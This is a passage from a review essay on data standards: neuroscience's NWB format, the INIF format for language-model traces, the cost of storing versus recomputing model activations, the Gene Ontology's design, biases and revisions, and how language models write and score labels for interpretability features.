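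The Allen Institute's data are better evidence that reuse can be productive. By the end of 2022, 104 papers and preprints had reused its two visual surveys, and their first authors came from 50 institutions. At least three papers studied the hippocampus, which the surveys were not designed to study but had recorded because the probes passed through it on their way to deeper visual areas. By comparison, de Vries and colleagues found that papers had reused only 28 of the 150 datasets in CRCNS, an older archive with no required format.

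It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to NWB. One user praised the "intuitive packaging in the NWB format", but de Vries and colleagues credit the size of the surveys, the documentation, AllenSDK and their outreach programme. A small, poorly documented dataset would probably attract few users in any format.

### Too restrictive and not restrictive enough

De Vries and colleagues, whose institute has invested heavily in NWB, support the format but report two criticisms of it. Some people find it too restrictive, because converting a laboratory's own files into valid NWB files often takes a dedicated programmer. Others find it not restrictive enough, because it doesn't enforce enough metadata conventions, especially for the tasks that animals perform.

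The schema is strict about where a voltage trace goes and which fields come with it. It is much looser about how to describe the mouse's task, and it defines no format for the contents of the group that holds analysis results. A laboratory can therefore take weeks to produce a valid file that lacks the information an outsider would need to reconstruct the experiment.

NeuroConv mostly helps with the first problem. It reads 47 formats, and its documentation has examples that convert a file in about five lines of code. Its developers worked with more than 50 laboratories and used existing libraries to read each format where possible. Because the libraries for different formats may need conflicting versions of the same software, users install only the readers they need.

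Mayorquin and colleagues acknowledge that obstacles to conversion remain. Many laboratories store data in MATLAB files or spreadsheets of their own design, which can change from one year to the next, and someone has to write and maintain custom readers for them. Recording systems also leave out facts such as calibration settings or details about the animal, which no converter can recover if nobody wrote them down. The developers are working on an assistant that uses a language model to write conversion code and then checks the output with NWB's inspection tool. This could save a lot of programming, but it would not supply the missing facts.

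Valid files with good metadata can still be hard to compare. The Allen Institute recorded the same visual areas with Neuropixels probes and with calcium imaging, which detects active neurons by their fluorescence. Both sets of results were in NWB, but a simple comparison of the cells' properties showed substantial discrepancies. The researchers could reconcile them only by accounting for the biases of each recording method and the processing that followed. Two dictionaries trained on the same layer could be just as hard to compare, even if their activations fit one schema.

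### INIF, a format for language-model traces

*INterpretability Interchange Format (INIF)* describes a JSON-based format for traces, which are the tokens a model read and generated, together with values attached to those tokens. The format is meant to carry data between programs that evaluate models and programs that examine their internals. It comes from the team behind NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs experiments on large open models for researchers who lack the hardware.

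One converter reads logs from Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute. A safety researcher could run an evaluation in Inspect, convert the log, and examine the model's internal state at the point where it gave a wrong answer. Inspect's logs come in more than one file format, and UK AISI's *Eval Logs* advises reading them through Inspect's Python library instead of parsing the files directly. NWB's developers similarly put a software layer between the user and the storage.

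An INIF file has three main parts, including metadata and a list of shared sequences. The metadata cover the model, the evaluation that produced the traces, the software packages and the times. The list of shared sequences saves space by storing repeated runs of tokens only once. If a thousand samples begin with the same 500-token system prompt, the file can hold those 500 tokens and a thousand short references to them, instead of half a million tokens.

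The third part contains the samples, one for each trace. Each sample has its tokens, the text of each message, named ranges of positions, and any evaluation scores. Each token has its text and its number in the model's vocabulary. It can also have extra values, such as its log-probability, the output of a probe, or the result of a logit lens, a method that converts an intermediate activation into a guess at the next token. The file stores these extra values only for tokens that have them.

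INIF stores labels that cover many tokens as annotations, each with a start and end position. The range excludes the end position, so in "The sky is blue", with one token per word and counting from 0, an annotation called "colour word" would run from 3 to 4. A long reasoning passage needs one annotation with two numbers, instead of a tag on each token.

Saving a file with a name ending in `.inif.json` produces plain JSON, which any program can open. A name ending in `.inif` produces an indexed archive that compresses each sample separately and keeps a short preview of each one in an uncompressed list. A program can browse the previews or open one sample without unpacking the others, and it can add samples while an evaluation is still running.

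This arrangement suits someone who reads one transcript at a time. A researcher who wants the blue feature's activation across all samples would have to decompress every one. HDF5 and Zarr involve a similar choice because both divide arrays into chunks. Large chunks require a reader to decompress data it does not need, while small chunks require more read operations, each of which is a separate network request in cloud storage. Mayorquin and colleagues conclude that the right chunk size depends on how people usually read the data. Hardly anyone has studied this for model activations.

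INIF could hold the blue feature's activations as extras on the tokens, but its description does not prescribe how to name them. One group might write `feature_4127` and another `L12/blue`, and neither name identifies the dictionary. This is the complaint that NWB is not restrictive enough, in a more serious form. NWB's way of building types suggests a remedy. A schema could define a general type for any value measured at each token, and then a type for feature activations that inherits from it and requires a model commit, a point in the computation and a dictionary version. (This is an illustration. INIF has no such types.)

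The format also has no place for general claims. It can record that feature 4,127 was active on one occurrence of the word "blue", but the claim that this feature represents the colour blue is about many texts and is supported by tests, so it would need a different kind of record.

INIF is at a very early stage. Its official repository is `ndif-team/inif` on GitHub, and according to the README, the programming interface may change without notice. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, lists 17 February as the date of release 0.0.1. In April the repository had one star and no forks, according to NDIF's page, *National Deep Inference Fabric*. By May it had 34 commits, and its format had changed noticeably. On 28 November, NDIF still offered version 0.0.1 for installation.

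INIF's published package and its repository describe different layouts. In the package's February release, labels sit on individual tokens, and a token with a negative number stands for a shared sequence. In the repository, labels are ranges, and a reference to a sequence has no number. A program written for the newer layout could mistake an old reference for an ordinary token. The repository's first example also calls the tokenizer setting `tokenizer`, while the package's example calls it `tokenizer_name`. Such changes are normal in a young project with few users, but they would matter much more if people had already archived thousands of files. INIF's developers therefore have good reason to settle the layout and put a format version in every file before that happens.

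### Storing activations or recomputing them

INIF keeps the tokens and a few selected values. The obvious alternative is to save every activation so that later researchers can analyse whatever they like. The space needed for the residual stream is

$$\text{bytes} = T \times L \times d \times b,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $L$ the number of layers, $d$ the length of the vector and $b$ the number of bytes per value. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. At 2 bytes each, one token takes up $80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720$ bytes. The table extends the calculation to other activations and to a million tokens, which is roughly the length of ten novels.

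| What the file holds | Bytes per token | A million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers only | 4 | 4 MB |
| Residual stream after every layer | 1,310,720 | 1.3 TB |
| Outputs of attention and MLPs | 2,621,440 | 2.6 TB |
| MLP neurons | 4,587,520 | 4.6 TB |
| Attention probabilities, in texts of 1,024 tokens | 5,248,000 | 5.2 TB |

The residual stream for a million tokens is about as large as the raw data from one of the Allen Institute's Neuropixels sessions. A billion tokens would need 1.3 petabytes, more than all the ordinary NWB files in DANDI at the end of 2025. Storing the same data as JSON would take several times more space, because JSON writes each number out as text.

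Recomputing the residual stream takes much less time than downloading it. As a rule of thumb, a model does about two operations per parameter for each token, so a million tokens take about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations. One data-centre GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would take about six minutes. The model's weights do not fit on most single GPUs, however, so the work would have to be split. Downloading the stored residual stream over a connection of one gigabit per second would take nearly three hours. Downloading the weights, at about 140 GB, would take around 20 minutes, and the researcher could then use them for any text.

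A researcher without suitable hardware can send an experiment to a model that someone else is running. *NNsight and NDIF*, by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, presents a system for studying models that are too big for researchers to run themselves. The system represents each experiment as an "Intervention Graph", which separates the experiment's design from the running of the model. A graph like this could be part of a finding's record. It would be far smaller than the activations, but useful only while somebody kept compatible software and the right model available.

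Recomputing an activation requires every item in the address from the previous section, whereas a stored activation keeps its value even if its author forgot to note the library version. For generated text, the record should contain the tokens that the model produced, so that a researcher can feed the whole trace back through the model in one pass without reproducing the random choices that selected each token. INIF already stores these tokens, which may be its most useful feature for recomputation. Its metadata include information about the model, but the format's description includes no requirement to specify a commit.

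If the experiment changed an activation while the model was running, the record also needs the details of that change, because rerunning the tokens alone would give the activations the model produces without it.

Even with a complete record, a rerun may not produce identical numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can vary with the GPU, the software version and the number of texts processed together. The differences are usually tiny, but they can matter for a feature close to its threshold, which may be zero in one run and slightly active in the next. The test activation suggested in the previous section should therefore be stored with the numerical precision and the largest difference that still counts as a match.

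Some activations are still worth storing. One feature's activation takes 2 bytes per token, or 2 MB for a million tokens. If about 100 features of a dictionary are active on each token, and each needs 6 bytes for its index and value, a million tokens take 600 MB, compared with 16 GB for the full vectors at that layer. A group that trains many dictionaries on the same layer may prefer to keep the full vectors on its own disks for a while. If the weights are likely to disappear, as with an intermediate checkpoint or a hosted model that its owner may retire, stored activations could soon be the only data left to study.

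### What neuroscience's experience means for models

Neuroscientists can't put a mouse back into the same state and record the session again with a better probe, so Gillon and colleagues worry about which raw data an archive can safely discard. They accept that processed data will sometimes have to suffice, but warn that processing can destroy information that later researchers need. For an open model, the weights and the tokens together serve as the raw data, and they are small enough to keep. The main risk is that someone deletes the weights or fails to record which weights were used.

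Aligning clocks takes effort in a neuroscience laboratory, but activations from one language model don't need this step because each belongs to a token position. Researchers do need to align tokens when they compare models with different tokenizers. "Blue" might be one token in the first model and two in the second, so a file that compares them needs to map both sets of tokens to the characters of the original text.

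Missing metadata should be easier to prevent in language model research than in neuroscience. An experimenter has to remember to record the mouse's age, but the program that runs a model already has the commit, library versions and settings in memory and could write them to the file automatically. It can't supply the reasoning behind the researcher's choices, such as why they used some texts and discarded others. This reasoning is the counterpart of the behavioural task in neuroscience, which has been the hardest part of an experiment to standardise in NWB.

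Interpretability research also has fewer source formats than neuroscience. NeuroConv has to handle proprietary files from equipment manufacturers, some of them undocumented. Interpretability researchers mostly use open-source libraries, and a few converters could cover a large share of their work. But these libraries change quickly, as the renaming in TransformerLens showed, so the converters would need constant maintenance.

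The third referee's objection applies to models with little change. A researcher who saves activations in a private format can finish a paper without extra work, while a shared format mostly benefits other people. Model researchers also have less incentive than neuroscientists to adopt a shared format, because they can recompute activations instead of obtaining another group's recordings. INIF's best chance of adoption may be its viewer, which is useful to a researcher even before anyone else adopts the format. It displays a trace as a web page, with the annotations highlighted and the extra values visible on each token.

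## The Gene Ontology as a shared vocabulary for function

People who record findings about a model's internals need shared terms, because even a complete file of activations does not settle what someone means by saying that feature 4,127 "represents blue". Biologists have been building a shared vocabulary, the Gene Ontology (GO), since 1998. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most widely used structured vocabulary in molecular biology, and its users have had many years to find its flaws.

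### Three databases, three vocabularies

Biologists finished sequencing the genome of budding yeast in 1996, a nematode worm in 1998 and the fruit fly in 2000. The genomes had a lot in common. According to *Gene Ontology* (Ashburner, Ball and colleagues, 2000), the project's founding paper, about 12% of the worm's roughly 18,000 genes encode proteins similar enough to yeast proteins to suggest what they do. Biologists could therefore learn about worms, flies and people from experiments on yeast, provided that a computer could match the descriptions of genes across species.

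Before the Gene Ontology (GO), each organism had its own database with its own vocabulary. *The Saccharomyces Genome Database*, a 2026 history of the yeast database, traces GO to conversations between Michael Ashburner of the fly database, Judith Blake of the mouse database and Mike Cherry of the yeast database. It stresses that they needed trust as well as technical work, since none of the three groups could own the result.

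The word "function" was itself ambiguous. Biologists might describe the function of the protein tubulin as "GTPase", a chemical activity, or as "constituent of the mitotic spindle", a structure that tubulin helps to build. Both are correct, but a program comparing the two descriptions would find nothing in common. Existing systems did not help much, because keyword lists did not state how the words were related, and the standard numbering system for enzymes covered only the reactions that enzymes catalyse.

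### Terms, relations and annotations

Ashburner and colleagues divided "function" into three vocabularies, now known as the aspects of GO. The definitions below are shortened from *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025), the consortium's latest account of the project. A gene product is the protein or RNA molecule that a gene encodes.

| Aspect | What a term describes | Example |
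|---|---|---|
| Molecular function | an activity that one gene product or complex performs, usually by direct contact with other molecules | *DNA-binding transcription factor activity* (GO:0003700) |
| Cellular component | the place in the cell where a gene product is active, or the complex it belongs to | *mitochondrion* (GO:0005739) |
| Biological process | a larger biological objective, which usually takes several gene products | *tricarboxylic acid cycle* (GO:0006099) |

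The number in an identifier is arbitrary and belongs to the term's definition, so editors can reword the name without breaking the databases that use the number. If they change the definition's meaning, they retire the term and create a new one with a new number.

The early GO mainly used two relations. "A is_a B" means that A is a subtype of B, and "A part_of B" means that A is a step or portion of B. The links form a directed acyclic graph, in which a term can have several parents. Each link runs from a narrower term to a broader one, and following the links upwards never leads back to the starting term.

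An annotation links one gene product to one term, cites a source, and includes an evidence code that identifies the kind of evidence. Because each annotation covers only one characteristic, a well-studied protein needs many.

Ashburner and colleagues give the example of Cdc9p, a yeast protein that joins strands of DNA. A curator annotates it to *DNA ligation*. That term has three parents, *DNA-dependent DNA replication*, *DNA repair* and *DNA recombination*, because all three processes need a joining step. The three parents all belong to DNA metabolism. From this single annotation, a program can follow the links upwards and infer that Cdc9p takes part in all four processes, so a search for repair genes in yeast, flies and mice will find it.

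The conclusion is valid only if every link from a term to its parent holds for every gene product below that link. Cdc9p performs the joining step in all three processes, but in 2000 nobody was sure whether a single enzyme did so in flies and mice. That uncertainty affects the conclusion, although Ashburner and colleagues wrote that it made no difference to the ontology. If another species had an enzyme that worked only in repair, annotating it to *DNA ligation* would make it appear in searches for replication genes.

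One remedy is a narrower term that includes the context, such as *histone H4 acetylation involved in response to DNA damage stimulus*. Such terms multiply quickly because any activity can combine with any process. The consortium has started to retire them in favour of GO-CAMs, models that link several annotations.

Curators can also record that a gene product lacks a particular function. These negative annotations must not be extended to broader terms, because a protein with no role in DNA ligation may still take part in DNA repair.

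### What the shared terms made possible

The newly sequenced fly genome was GO's first big test. Biologists assigned function and process terms to half of the fly's genes with little human intervention. Ashburner and colleagues also looked at about 100 yeast experiments, in which one group of genes tended to become active together. The genes' names would have meant little to most biologists, but their process annotations showed that the group was involved in protein folding. The function and component annotations matched the group less well, which supports keeping the three aspects separate.

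The founders mainly hoped to transfer knowledge between species, and the consortium now does this systematically. For each family of related proteins, curators mark the branches of the evolutionary tree where the family gained or lost a function, then use these to infer the functions of its proteins in living species. Experimental evidence alone covered 68% of human protein-coding genes, while the first version of the inferred set covered 82%. Coverage is much lower in species more distantly related to common laboratory animals, averaging 43% of genes in plants and 35% in archaea, a group of single-celled organisms.

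### Enrichment analysis

Researchers most often use GO to make sense of long lists of genes. An experiment might compare diseased tissue with healthy tissue and produce a "hit list" of genes whose activity differs. According to the 2018 paper *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology*, the standard next step is an enrichment analysis, which looks for GO terms that occur in the hit list more often than expected by chance.

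Suppose that the background contains $N$ genes, of which $K$ have a certain term, and that the hit list contains $n$ genes, of which $k$ have the term. If the list were a random draw from the background, the probability of finding at least $k$ such genes would be

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

This is the hypergeometric test. Each fraction is the number of ways to draw $n$ genes of which exactly $i$ have the term, divided by the number of ways to draw any $n$ genes.

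For a small invented example, take a genome of 20 genes, 5 of them annotated to *DNA repair*. A hit list of 4 genes would contain one repair gene on average. If it contains 3, the probability is

$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}\binom{15}{1}+\binom{5}{4}\binom{15}{0}}{\binom{20}{4}} = \frac{150+5}{4845} \approx 0.032.$$

How strongly this suggests that the experiment is related to DNA repair depends on which genes are used as the background. Suppose the equipment could detect only 10 of the 20 genes, including all 5 repair genes. The other 10 could never have been on the list, so they should not count. The probability is then $55/210$, or about 0.26, which is too high to be good evidence of a link to DNA repair.

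Testing many terms can also produce false positives. Among 1,000 irrelevant terms, up to about 50 will have probabilities below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For all 25,699 process terms in GO in July 2025, this would give a threshold of about 0.000002. The small example could never reach that threshold, since even a list of 4 repair genes has a probability of about 0.001. Less strict corrections limit the proportion of false positives among the reported terms.

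Genes annotated to a narrow term also count towards all its broader terms in the graph, so one real effect can make many related terms significant. Aleksander and colleagues report that long lists of similar terms are among their users' most common concerns. They found that using only the reviewed, inherited annotations for human genes makes these lists much shorter and still identifies the relevant biology.

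### Size and use

The Gene Ontology (GO) grew almost ninefold in 25 years. *The Ontology of the Gene Ontology* (Smith, Williams and Schulze-Kremer, 2003) provides the figures for 2003.

| Date | Process terms | Function terms | Component terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | 1,923 | 2,094 | 490 | 4,507 |
| June 2003 | 7,290 | 5,396 | 1,297 | 13,983 |
| July 2025 | 25,699 | 10,155 | 4,052 | 39,906 |

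The total has since fallen. Gene Ontology's *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026) lists 38,560 terms and about 8.9 million annotations, covering 1.7 million gene products from 5,557 species. The June release, announced in Gene Ontology's *Important* (2026), had 38,263 terms and 14.7 million annotations, but only 171 species. The June release also reorganised the annotation files, so these differences probably reflect a change in what the files include rather than in biological knowledge, though the announcement does not explain the figures. The total number of annotations is therefore a poor measure of how much GO contains.

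The number of annotations based directly on experiments is more informative. In July 2025 there were 1,135,364, from more than 185,000 papers, up from 996,903 in November 2022. These counts exclude direct annotations to *protein binding*. Experiments support roughly one in eight of the annotations in the March release. Most of the others are inferred, for example from similarity to a protein that has been studied.

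Pitarch and colleagues report that thousands of researchers use GO every day and that it has been cited more than 159,000 times. It also has uses that its founders probably didn't plan for. The consortium revised its terms for how microbes attack their hosts partly to help screen genetic sequences for dangerous functions, as US government rules require. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, used GO as a source of rewards when it trained rBio, a language model for cell biology. Any bias in the annotations can therefore spread to the tools and models that rely on GO.

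### A few papers describe many proteins

Most papers that GO's curators read are about one protein or a handful, but a few report experiments on hundreds or thousands at once. Schnoes, Ream and colleagues (2013), in *Biases in the Experimental Annotations of Protein Function*, measured how much these large experiments contribute. They took every experimental annotation in a major GO database as of December 2011 and grouped the source articles by how many proteins each one annotated.

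| Proteins per article | Articles | Share of articles | Share of proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41,156 | 54% | 17% |
| 2–9 | 32,201 | 42% | 37% |
| 10–99 | 2,672 | 3.5% | 21% |
| 100 or more | 108 | 0.14% | 25% |

108 of 76,137 articles supplied the annotations for a quarter of the proteins. This matters partly because large experiments reveal different kinds of facts from small ones. A typical large experiment applies one technique to everything. Microscopy, for instance, can show where thousands of proteins are in the cell without showing what any of them does. In the articles on 100 or more proteins, 57% of the assigned terms were cellular components and 5% were molecular functions. In the smaller studies, components made up 17–25% and functions 22–26%. The terms from large experiments were also less specific.

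The effect varies a lot between species. Large experiments were the only experimental source for 62% of the annotated proteins in fission yeast and 35% in humans, but only 9% in budding yeast and 0.2% in rats. Differences between two species in GO may therefore partly reflect the methods biologists used to study them.

Some terms depend almost entirely on a few articles. Schnoes and colleagues found that the 50 articles that annotated the most proteins supplied 88% of the fly annotations to one component of the cell's machinery for editing RNA. A systematic error in one such article could affect most of what GO contains on the subject. They consider some bias of this kind unavoidable with the available techniques. They could measure it only because every annotation cites its source, which also lets users remove the annotations from a large experiment they distrust.

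### Well-known genes become better known

Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, studied which human genes receive the annotations. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

$$G = \frac{1}{2\bar{x}} \cdot \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} |x_i - x_j|.$$

Here $x_i$ is gene $i$'s count of annotations, $\bar{x}$ is the average count, and $n$ is the number of genes. The coefficient is the average gap between two genes' counts, divided by twice the average count. It is 0 if all genes have the same number of annotations, and approaches 1 if a single gene has nearly all of them. Haynes and colleagues left out the component aspect and any annotations that no curator had reviewed. The coefficient rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017, and seven other measures of inequality also rose. Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues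 (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, found that 16% of human genes had 58% of the annotations.

Haynes and colleagues attribute the inequality in annotations between genes to a loop in the way biologists work. An experiment produces a list of genes, enrichment analysis picks out the terms those genes share, and researchers follow up the genes with those terms. Their papers then lead to more annotations for the same genes. A gene with no annotations can't contribute to any term, so nobody follows it up. Haynes and colleagues tested this explanation by simulating several patterns of growth from the first release of GO. The real history most closely matched the simulations in which genes with many annotations gained an increasing share of the new ones. However, inequality fell in some of the 12 other species they examined.

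The calculation includes only genes with at least one annotation, which rose in number from 9,664 in 2001 to 17,314 in 2017. It therefore misses the biggest inequality in 2001, between genes with some annotations and genes with none. If $f$ is the fraction of genes that have annotations and $G$ is the coefficient for those genes, the coefficient for all genes is $1 - f(1-G)$. With the paper's counts and its list of 20,698 protein-coding genes, this gives about 0.65 for 2001 and 0.56 for 2017. So GO spread to many more genes, while annotations became less evenly distributed among the genes that had them. A project tracking its vocabulary's coverage should probably publish both coefficients.

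The second part of the study tested whether disease research follows the annotations. Haynes and colleagues had combined gene-activity data from 619 studies of 104 conditions, involving more than 41,000 patients. If researchers chose genes by the strength of the molecular evidence, the genes whose activity changed most in a disease would have the most papers about that disease. The rank correlation between change in activity and number of papers was −0.003, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between the number of papers and the number of GO annotations was 0.110.

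That is statistically clear but weak, and it doesn't show that the annotations attracted the researchers. Curators take annotations from papers, so a popular gene would have more annotations anyway. Gene activity is also only one kind of evidence. As the paper acknowledges, biologists have good reasons to study BRCA1 in breast cancer that activity data might not show. Genes with strong evidence and hardly any papers are more worrying. Haynes and colleagues had earlier linked one such gene, *PTK7*, to lung cancer, and a drug aimed at it had completed a first clinical trial by the time they wrote.

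### Whether the release changes the answer

Because GO and its annotations keep changing, an enrichment analysis from 2010 might give different results if rerun today. Huntley, Sawford and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve*, warn that users sometimes miss these changes, which can alter how an analysis is interpreted. Researchers disagree about how much difference the changes make.

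Pitarch and colleagues describe two studies with reassuring results. Groß and colleagues found, in both simulated and real data, that results were surprisingly stable as long as a closely related term counted as a match when the original term disappeared. Clarke and colleagues ran archived GO releases on datasets where they had expectations about the right answers, and found that performance improved with later releases. They tested only the regions of GO relevant to those datasets.

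Tomczak and colleagues, by contrast, analyzed gene lists from 104 diseases using releases that spanned a decade, and found little consistency between the results from early and recent releases. Results from GOtrack, a public server for checking how a list's results change from release to release, fall in between, with about half of 2,500 human gene lists having stable results.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Results have to change in order to improve, so the improvement that Clarke and colleagues found is compatible with the inconsistency that Tomczak and colleagues found. Groß and colleagues looked for a similar term rather than the same one, which is an easier standard to meet. A biologist who wants to know roughly which processes an experiment involved need not worry much about which release they use, but someone basing a follow-up study on one particular term should be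 more careful. It is also hard to tell from this kind of study whether the ontology or the annotations caused a change, because both are updated together.

The consortium advises everyone to cite the release they used, and it archives each release with a DOI. Its own paper shows why a citation that a machine can follow is useful. One sentence compares the July 2025 release with an earlier one that it misdates as "2025-11-03", but the link beside the date leads to the correct release, from November 2022.

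Renaming or moving a data file can cause trouble even when its content is fine. In June 2026 the human annotation file `goa_human.gaf.gz` became `HUMAN-uniprot.gaf.gz` and moved to a different folder. Gene Ontology gave users until July to update their scripts and said it would redirect the old addresses where possible until September, after which they would stop working. A script that silently downloads the current release instead of the cited one does more damage than a script that fails, because the failure is easy to notice.

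### Loose logic and later repairs

In 2003, Smith and colleagues argued that GO was not really an ontology as philosophers or computer scientists use the word. Their main complaint was that the consortium had put adding terms quickly ahead of logical coherence, which made it unclear what a program could safely infer.

Their clearest example was part_of. In the GO of 2003, a membrane was part of a cell, which is true of every cell, but so was a flagellum, the tail that only some cells have and use to swim. The regulation of sleep was part of sleep, though it is better described as something that influences sleep. Officially, part_of meant that one thing *can* be part of another. Programs were supposed to be able to chain these links together, but this definition makes the results unreliable. A trunk can be part of a mammal, and a mammal can be part of a wolf pack, so a program would wrongly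 conclude that a trunk can be part of a wolf pack.

The is_a relation had similar faults. GO classified all transport as a kind of "cell growth and/or maintenance", so the transport of a virus's proteins inside an infected cell would fall under it too. Some molecular functions, such as "anti-coagulant", were defined as substances. The consortium responded in March 2003 by adding "activity" to nearly all function names, but it left the definitions unchanged.

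Smith and colleagues also listed the benefits of the consortium's approach. Work could start at once, biologists could add terms without a complicated formal procedure, and databases could use the identifiers without worrying about the hierarchy. Bada, Stevens and Goble (2004), in *A short study on the success of the Gene Ontology*, made a stronger case for usability. They noted that most ontologies had never been used outside the groups that built them, and attributed GO's success to community involvement, clear goals, limited scope, a simple structure, continuous evolution, active curation and early use. GO's founders were among the paper's co-authors, so it is not an independent assessment, and a study of one success cannot show which of its characteristics mattered. But GO did attract users, which gave the consortium a reason to repair it.

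GO fixed some of its problems fairly soon. It adopted a common set of precisely defined relations that biologists working on several ontologies had agreed on, and it added relations between the three aspects, which the original design had kept separate. GO now comes in three editions so that users can choose how much logic they need. The basic edition has is_a, part_of and three relations for regulation, while the fullest has dozens more relations and links to outside vocabularies for chemicals, cell types and anatomy.

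The clutter took longer to deal with. For many years GO grew as curators requested new terms for experimental results that no existing term described. Specialists also added many terms at once, as in a 2011 project that increased the number of terms on heart development from 12 to 280. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the parts of GO were still consistent with each other.

For about the past five years, the consortium has put more effort into reviewing existing terms. Between November 2022 and July 2025 it added 768 terms and retired 4,173, about a tenth of the total. Biological process lost 2,600 terms, far more than the other aspects. Some described a single chemical reaction, which belongs under molecular function. Others described the effects of experimentally disrupting a gene rather than the gene's normal role. More than 1,000 retirements came from the branch for enzyme activities,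 where some terms named chemicals that the enzymes never encounter in a living cell.

A retired term keeps its identifier, and a "replaced_by" tag points to its direct replacement if there is one. Since 2022 the consortium has used this method instead of merging terms. Curators also have to review the annotations that use a retired term. When the consortium retired a set of terms for proteins that bind to histones, which package DNA, curators went through more than 2,000 annotations by hand. The old terms recorded only that a protein binds to a histone, while the new ones distinguish proteins that add, read or erase a chemical mark.

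Bada and colleagues were probably right that a stricter GO would have grown more slowly and found fewer users, but Smith and colleagues were right that somebody would have to sort out the logic later. GO could postpone this work because stable identifiers and archived releases let the consortium change terms without losing track of the old ones. Smith and colleagues also complained that the consortium had not recorded why it classified terms as it did, so outsiders could not re-examine its reasoning. That omission is harder to fix later, but a new vocabulary could avoid it by storing a sentence of explanation with every term.

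### Ontologies built from data

Experts built GO from the top down, using their existing knowledge to choose its categories. An ontology can also come directly from data. In *A gene ontology inferred from molecular networks*, Dutkowski, Kramer and colleagues (2013) built one for budding yeast, called NeXO (network-extracted ontology), without giving their program GO's categories.

They began with four networks of yeast genes. The first linked genes whose proteins physically attach to each other, and the second linked genes that become active together. The third was based on how genes affect each other when biologists delete them, and the fourth on a mixture of evidence.

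The program then joined genes with similar patterns of links into groups, and those groups into larger ones, until it had a tree containing every gene. Each group became a term. Every group in such a tree has exactly two subgroups and one parent, which is often unrealistic, so the program next allowed groups to have more subgroups, or a second parent, where the data supported it. The resulting ontology was a directed acyclic graph like GO's, with 4,123 terms and 5,766 relations.

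To identify the groups, Dutkowski and colleagues matched them to GO terms with similar genes and a similar place in the hierarchy. About a third of the NeXO terms had a match. NeXO recovered 58% of GO's cellular components for yeast but only about a quarter of its processes and functions. *Identifying Candida albicans Gene Networks Involved in Pathogenicity* applied a later version of the method to a different yeast and found the same imbalance, with 71% of components, 18% of processes and 21% of functions. Proteins that form one structure have dense links to each other, so a clustering program finds them easily, but two enzymes that perform the same reaction in different parts of the cell may have no links.

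Biologists mostly use GO to find terms that are enriched in a set of genes, and NeXO did well at this. Dutkowski and colleagues tested it on the genes that yeast needs to grow in each of 418 conditions, using data that had not been used to build it. NeXO had enriched terms for 244 of the conditions, more than any one of GO's three aspects. Two of the networks used to build NeXO had been tuned using GO, which might have inflated the agreement between the two ontologies, but the agreement was very similar without those networks.

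The unmatched terms could be errors or discoveries. To check some of them, Dutkowski and colleagues ran new experiments on 73 genes listed in NeXO under the term for the Golgi apparatus, which sorts and ships proteins within the cell, or under its subterms. Two of these genes, *NNF2* and the little-studied *YEL043W*, formed a small group with no counterpart in GO. When the researchers deleted each gene in combination with hundreds of others, the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.84, compared with an average of 0.02 for random pairs. Other NeXO terms described structures that were already in the literature but missing from GO. The GO editors accepted several of these, including a parent term for two related complexes that rearrange the packaging of DNA.

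The main drawback is that a NeXO term without a match has only a number. In *Integrating Information in Biological Ontologies and Molecular Networks to Infer Novel Terms*, Li and Yip (2016) criticised NeXO and its successor for ignoring the knowledge already in GO and for not distinguishing between the three aspects. Their method, Unicorn, learns from part of the existing GO before proposing new terms. This makes its proposals easier to fit into GO, but presumably also more like what GO already contains.

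A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is much like NeXO. Its features come from data and are numbered rather than named, and some may correspond to nothing anyone has thought of naming. But Dutkowski and colleagues could name a third of NeXO's terms by comparing each term's genes with the lists of genes that GO had already named. Features have no curated vocabulary to match against, so someone has to write each label from scratch.

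## Labels and vocabularies for the features of neural networks

Language models write nearly all the labels for features, because dictionaries are too large for people to label by hand. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million features. The labels are easy to read, but a program can't reliably tell whether two of them mean the same thing.

### How a language model writes and scores a label

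Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe the usual procedure. Once a language model has written a label from passages on which the feature is active, it uses the label to predict the feature's activation on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predictions $p_t$ and the real activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(p_t-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)^2}},$$

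where $t$ runs over the tokens and a bar marks an average. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and a score near 0 means that the label is no help.

The table gives an invented test of two labels for the blue feature.

| Token | Real activation | Prediction from "the word 'blue'" | Prediction from "shades of blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 8 | 10 | 10 |
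| chair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| navy | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| red | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first label scores 0.87 and the second 0.90, but both would have scored a perfect 1 if the test had not included "navy". A score therefore means little without the texts used to compute it.

Labelling features has become much cheaper. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found that the labels resembled those written by people.

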